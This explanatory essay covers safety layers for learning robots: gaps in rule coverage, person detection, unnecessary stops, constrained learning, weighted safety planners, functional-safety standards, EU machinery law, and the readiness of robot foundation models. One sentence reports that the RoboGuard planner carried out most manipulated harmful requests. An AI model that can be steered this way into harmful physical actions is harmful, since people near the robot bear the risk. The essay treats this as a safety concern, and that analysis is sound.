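A safety layer enforces only the rules it has, and many accidents happen in situations that nobody considered. More than half of the dangers that LabGuard missed in simulated chemistry work were of types that none of its monitors covered. Learning makes this problem worse, because a hazard analysis usually starts from the robot's tasks, and a robot that takes new instructions every few minutes has no fixed list of tasks. The law had a similar limit in the 1990s. The Machinery Directive, as Seward and colleagues quoted it, tied a manufacturer's obligations to hazards under the conditions the manufacturer foresaw.

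Designers can close much of this gap by writing rules about the harm instead of its causes. The Ranger team found that many different failures led to dangerous movement, so their system only had to detect that movement. A limit on speed or contact energy also applies to movements nobody anticipated. A list of permitted places and tasks is stricter, because it excludes everything the designers didn't think of, but the robot can then do less.

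This reply doesn't work for harm that has little to do with movement. A robot can serve peanuts to someone with an allergy while obeying every limit on speed and force. A rule in ordinary language can cover that case, but applying the rule requires a learned model.

### Safety layers that have to recognise people

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imagined accident with a warehouse forklift that uses AI to detect imminent collisions and apply the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system doesn't recognise the person, and the brake never engages. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and there is no record from which to work out its cause.

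In this example the safety layer is itself the learned component, so the first two premises count against it too. The braking rule may be only one line long, but it does nothing if the software feeding it wrongly reports an empty aisle.

A person detector is at least easier to test than a controller, because it only has to detect people. But to show that it misses fewer than one person in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 separate encounters without a miss, covering the lighting, clothing and postures of the actual workplace. A hundred video frames of the same worker don't count as a hundred encounters. The Bristol design can keep a detection active until a timer runs out, which covers brief lapses in detection but doesn't protect a person the software never detected.

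It is safer to let the learned detector add restrictions but never lift them. A plain laser scanner could stop a warehouse robot for any object within a metre, for example, while a learned detector slows the robot earlier if it recognises a person further away. If the detector misses someone, the scanner still stops the robot, as long as the person is in the scanner's view and the robot can stop from full speed within a metre. This arrangement is harder to use when the robot has to approach or touch things. The runway robot 4MOB, for example, needed a third scanner to distinguish lamps from legs.

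### Robots that stop too often

Too much caution can make a robot useless, and it can also make it more dangerous, because people tend to switch off a safety function they find annoying. The developers of the F-16's collision avoidance system feared this, and one of Ranger's runaways happened after an operator had disabled a check.

Both the number of safety rules and the level of caution in each one affect how much they delay a robot's work. Woodman and colleagues acknowledge that their system can cause delays, but blame only the level of caution. If each of their 22 rules caused one unnecessary stop every 100 hours, independently of the others, the robot would stop unnecessarily about every four and a half hours. A designer who adds rules therefore has to make each one more precise to keep unnecessary stops from becoming more frequent.

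Engineers can measure how much caution hinders a robot's work, and they can reduce that effect. SMOF rejects rules that leave the robot unable to do its work, and most of the filters tested on robot arms changed task success only slightly on average. Individual cases can be much worse than the average, though. One filtered arm almost never finished its task when an obstacle blocked its usual route.

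### When stopping causes harm

Stopping a robot is not always safe. Some robots fall when they lose power, and a robot that has pinned someone against a wall needs to back away. If the right response depends on the situation, the safety layer has to identify the situation, and it could then grow into a second controller that is as hard to check as the first.

European Union machinery rules already account for part of this problem. They require an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. They exempt machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

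A layer can often meet this requirement with a short list of responses that engineers have checked in advance. Europe's ATV cargo ship needed only one escape manoeuvre, and Digit can slow down before it cuts the power. The layer stays small as long as a few responses cover most emergencies. This approach works less well for a robot on a crowded pavement, where standing still, moving left and moving right could each be wrong.

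### Training the controller to be safe

Developers can also try to make the controller itself avoid harm. In constrained learning, the controller earns a reward for doing its task and incurs a cost for each unsafe event. Training looks for the controller π that solves:

maximise *R*(π), subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

Here *R* is the average total reward per run, *C* is the average total cost and *d* is the limit that the developer allows. A common method combines the two into a single score:

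*R*(π) − λ × (*C*(π) − *d*)

In this formula, λ is a penalty weight, not an accident rate. The training program raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, so developers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

The limit applies to an average, so if each collision counts as 1 and *d* is 0.01, the controller may collide once in every 100 runs. If children appear in only one run in 100, it could collide every time a child is present and still meet the limit. A barrier filter checks every command, but its guarantee depends on the sensors and the model of the robot. Constrained learning also offers no guarantee about situations that differ from those in training.

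Training safety into a controller has advantages. A controller that has learned to avoid a glass can plan a route around it from the start, while a filter may only stop the arm in front of the glass. Training can also cover hazards that nobody has written a rule for, since examples can teach distinctions that are hard to put into words.

Experiments with robot models from 2025 and 2026 show the benefit and limits of training, although none of them used constrained learning. After training on varied recordings, π0.5 avoided an obstacle in most runs without a filter, but it did much worse in unfamiliar situations. RoboGuard's planner, working by itself, refused almost all plainly harmful requests but carried out most of the manipulated ones. Even the much newer GPT-6 Astra sometimes caused harm without a safety layer.

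These results favour using both methods. If training halves the number of dangerous commands and the layer still catches the same share of them, the robot's accident rate also halves. But with training alone, developers still face the original problem of showing that accidents are rare.

### Weighing safety against the task

Members of the Lancaster team later moved away from fixed limits. In their 2007 study, Seward and colleagues argued that robots in changing surroundings probably cannot rely on isolation or limits on movement, because too many restrictions would keep them from working. They wanted the robot's own planner to become mainly responsible for safety.

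Their planner treats everything as uncertain, including the robot's present situation. For each possible action, it predicts the likely outcomes and uses fault trees to estimate the chance of an accident. It weights that chance by the accident's severity to get a safety value, *V*_safe. A second value, *V*_task, measures progress towards the target. The planner picks the action with the highest total:

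*V*_total = *W* × *V*_safe + (1 − *W*) × *V*_task

The weight *W* runs from 0, where only the task counts, to 1, where only safety counts.

In the paper's example, an excavator on rough ground can turn gently to the right or drive straight on. The turn has an 80 per cent chance of leading to smooth ground, which scores 0.7 for safety, and a 20 per cent chance of leading to rough ground, which scores 0.5. Driving on has a 90 per cent chance of leading to very rough ground, with a score of 0.3, and a 10 per cent chance of taking the machine near a person, with a score of 0.2. Leaving aside doubt about the current state, the safety values are:

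turn: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

drive on: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.29

The paper gives no task values for this example. Suppose they are 0.4 for the turn and 0.9 for driving on, because the target is straight ahead. The choice then depends on the weight:

| Weight on safety | Total for turning | Total for driving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.60 | Drive on |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.44 | Turn |

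With equal weights, the excavator accepts a one-in-ten chance of ending up near a person because that route is faster.

The group tested the planner in simulation, with a trench across the excavator's path. In one set of runs, the excavator had a very uncertain picture of how the ground sloped:

| Weight on safety | Decisions to move | Decisions only to look |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21 | None |
| 0.5 | 21 | 1 |
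| 0.75 | 22 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 23 |

The most cautious excavator needed 49 decisions in all, more than twice as many as the least cautious one, mostly because it kept stopping to examine the ground. In tests with a weight of 0.1, the excavator failed to avoid the trench and toppled over.

Unlike a fixed threshold, this planner can gather more information when its estimates are uncertain and move on when they are more certain. For a given weight, the highest risk it estimated during a run stayed fairly constant, even when its map became less certain. But these were the planner's own estimates, so a person missing from its model of the site would not have raised them. It also planned only two steps ahead and sometimes steered towards the trench before turning away.

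The adjustable weight is also a problem. The paper intends for users to be able to change it, and suggests that completing the task might matter more for a military robot. A site manager who was behind schedule could lower it for the same reason. The workers near the excavator would bear the extra risk, although they had no say in the setting.

### Where these approaches conflict with fixed rules

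The approaches usually work together. The layer removes every action that breaks a rule, and the planner or trained controller chooses among the rest. In the excavator example, a rule against any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of ending near a person would forbid driving on, whatever the weight. The planner could still decide when to turn and when to stop and look.

Fixed rules can conflict, so that every available action breaks one, and following a rule can be more dangerous than breaking it. Suppose an excavator begins to slide down a slope towards a worker, and can avoid the worker only by driving through a prohibited zone. A planner that compares the risks might enter the zone, but a fixed rule would keep the machine out unless the designers had foreseen the case and ranked the two hazards.

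Letting the controller override the rule would help in that case, but the controller could then also override it whenever it was wrong about the danger. The choice depends on how often real exceptions occur compared with false ones. Designers cannot reliably estimate the false exceptions for a learned controller that nobody can fully check, which is a good reason to keep the rule. They can then write an explicit exception for each real case they discover.

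### What functional-safety standards require

Industrial standards already treat a small safety layer differently from the rest of the software. They grade each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously. Performance level d, the grade reported for Digit's safety functions, requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours.

Engineers demonstrate this by calculation, using the failure rates of the parts, how the parts back each other up, and how well the system detects its own faults, rather than by running the robot for three million hours. They control software errors by following a prescribed development process. This approach suits a relay, a speed sensor or a short program, but it is hard to apply to a neural network, which can misread an image even when no part is broken.

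The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, specifies requirements for individual safety functions in more detail than the previous edition. It also includes ISO's formerly separate guidance on robots working beside people. A separate standard for balancing robots is still a draft.

### What European law requires of machines that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, covers machines that learn new actions, including on construction sites. It counts software sold separately as a safety component if it performs a safety function, so a commercial safety filter could qualify. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover risks from any intended change in the machine's behaviour after sale.

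The regulation is stricter about learning in the safety function itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six product categories that need assessment by an outside body. Two concern machine learning systems that ensure safety functions: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in. A learned task controller with a conventional safety layer would therefore fall into neither category, which gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep learning out of the layer.

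The scope of the two categories is unclear because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" (Cristal Standards, 2025). The term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it might also cover those that learned only during development. Most learned components, including a typical person detector, are of the second type. On the narrow reading, the forklift's emergency brake could therefore be exempt from the compulsory outside assessment.

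Other requirements in the regulation resemble the rules that researchers reached by experiment. If part of a protective device fails, the machine must not start, or its moving parts must stop. Agarwal's research filter would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, because it carries out the model's original command when it finds no safe alternative. For a balancing robot, stopping the motors may cause a fall, and the regulation also requires machines to be stable enough not to fall. Self-evolving control systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, which amounts to a fixed boundary around learned behaviour.

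The rules changed again in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk products. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
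| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, though the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards developed for the AI Act to show that they comply. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee.

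Their concern is reasonable, but the wait is only partly due to moving machinery to its own law, since the same amendment also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028. Between January 2027 and that date, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements and compulsory outside assessments will still apply.

The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts as one if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only assists the user or improves performance. An emergency brake clearly meets that test, but a system that helps a driver notice people could be harder to classify, especially if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience. Ståhl and Romani warn that any further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking too.

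### How ready robot models are for industry

Developers of learned controllers have so far published little that would help with such an assessment. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) examined 324 robotic foundation models, trained broadly enough to adapt to different tasks or robots. They drew up 149 criteria for industrial use and had a language model judge from each publication which criteria the robot model met.

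The best, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met about 12 per cent. Its strength was adaptability, where it met 44 per cent of the criteria, the highest score that any model achieved in any area. The results for safety were much worse:

| Area | Models that met at least one criterion | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 75.6% | 8.9% |
| Real-time performance | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Working with people | 5.2% | 0.7% |
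| Safety and compliance | 3.4% | 0.3% |

Only 11 of the 324 models met any safety criterion. The survey found no clear improvement in any area over the years, even though the number of publications rose sharply in 2025.

The scores are probably somewhat too low. When an expert judged three of the publications by hand, the language model had missed 7 of the 31 criteria that the expert considered met. The two agreed on 96.6 per cent of all judgements, partly because most criteria were plainly not met. Even if the model missed safety criteria several times as often, the overall result for safety would still be poor.

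The survey measures what developers report about their models, not how often robots injure people. A company could put a well-tested safety layer around a model that scored zero without changing the model's score. Kube and colleagues, two of whom work for Siemens, suggest that industrial systems may need to separate reasoning and verification from the part that generates movements. For now, a factory that wants to use one of these models will have to get most of its safety evidence from the equipment around the model.
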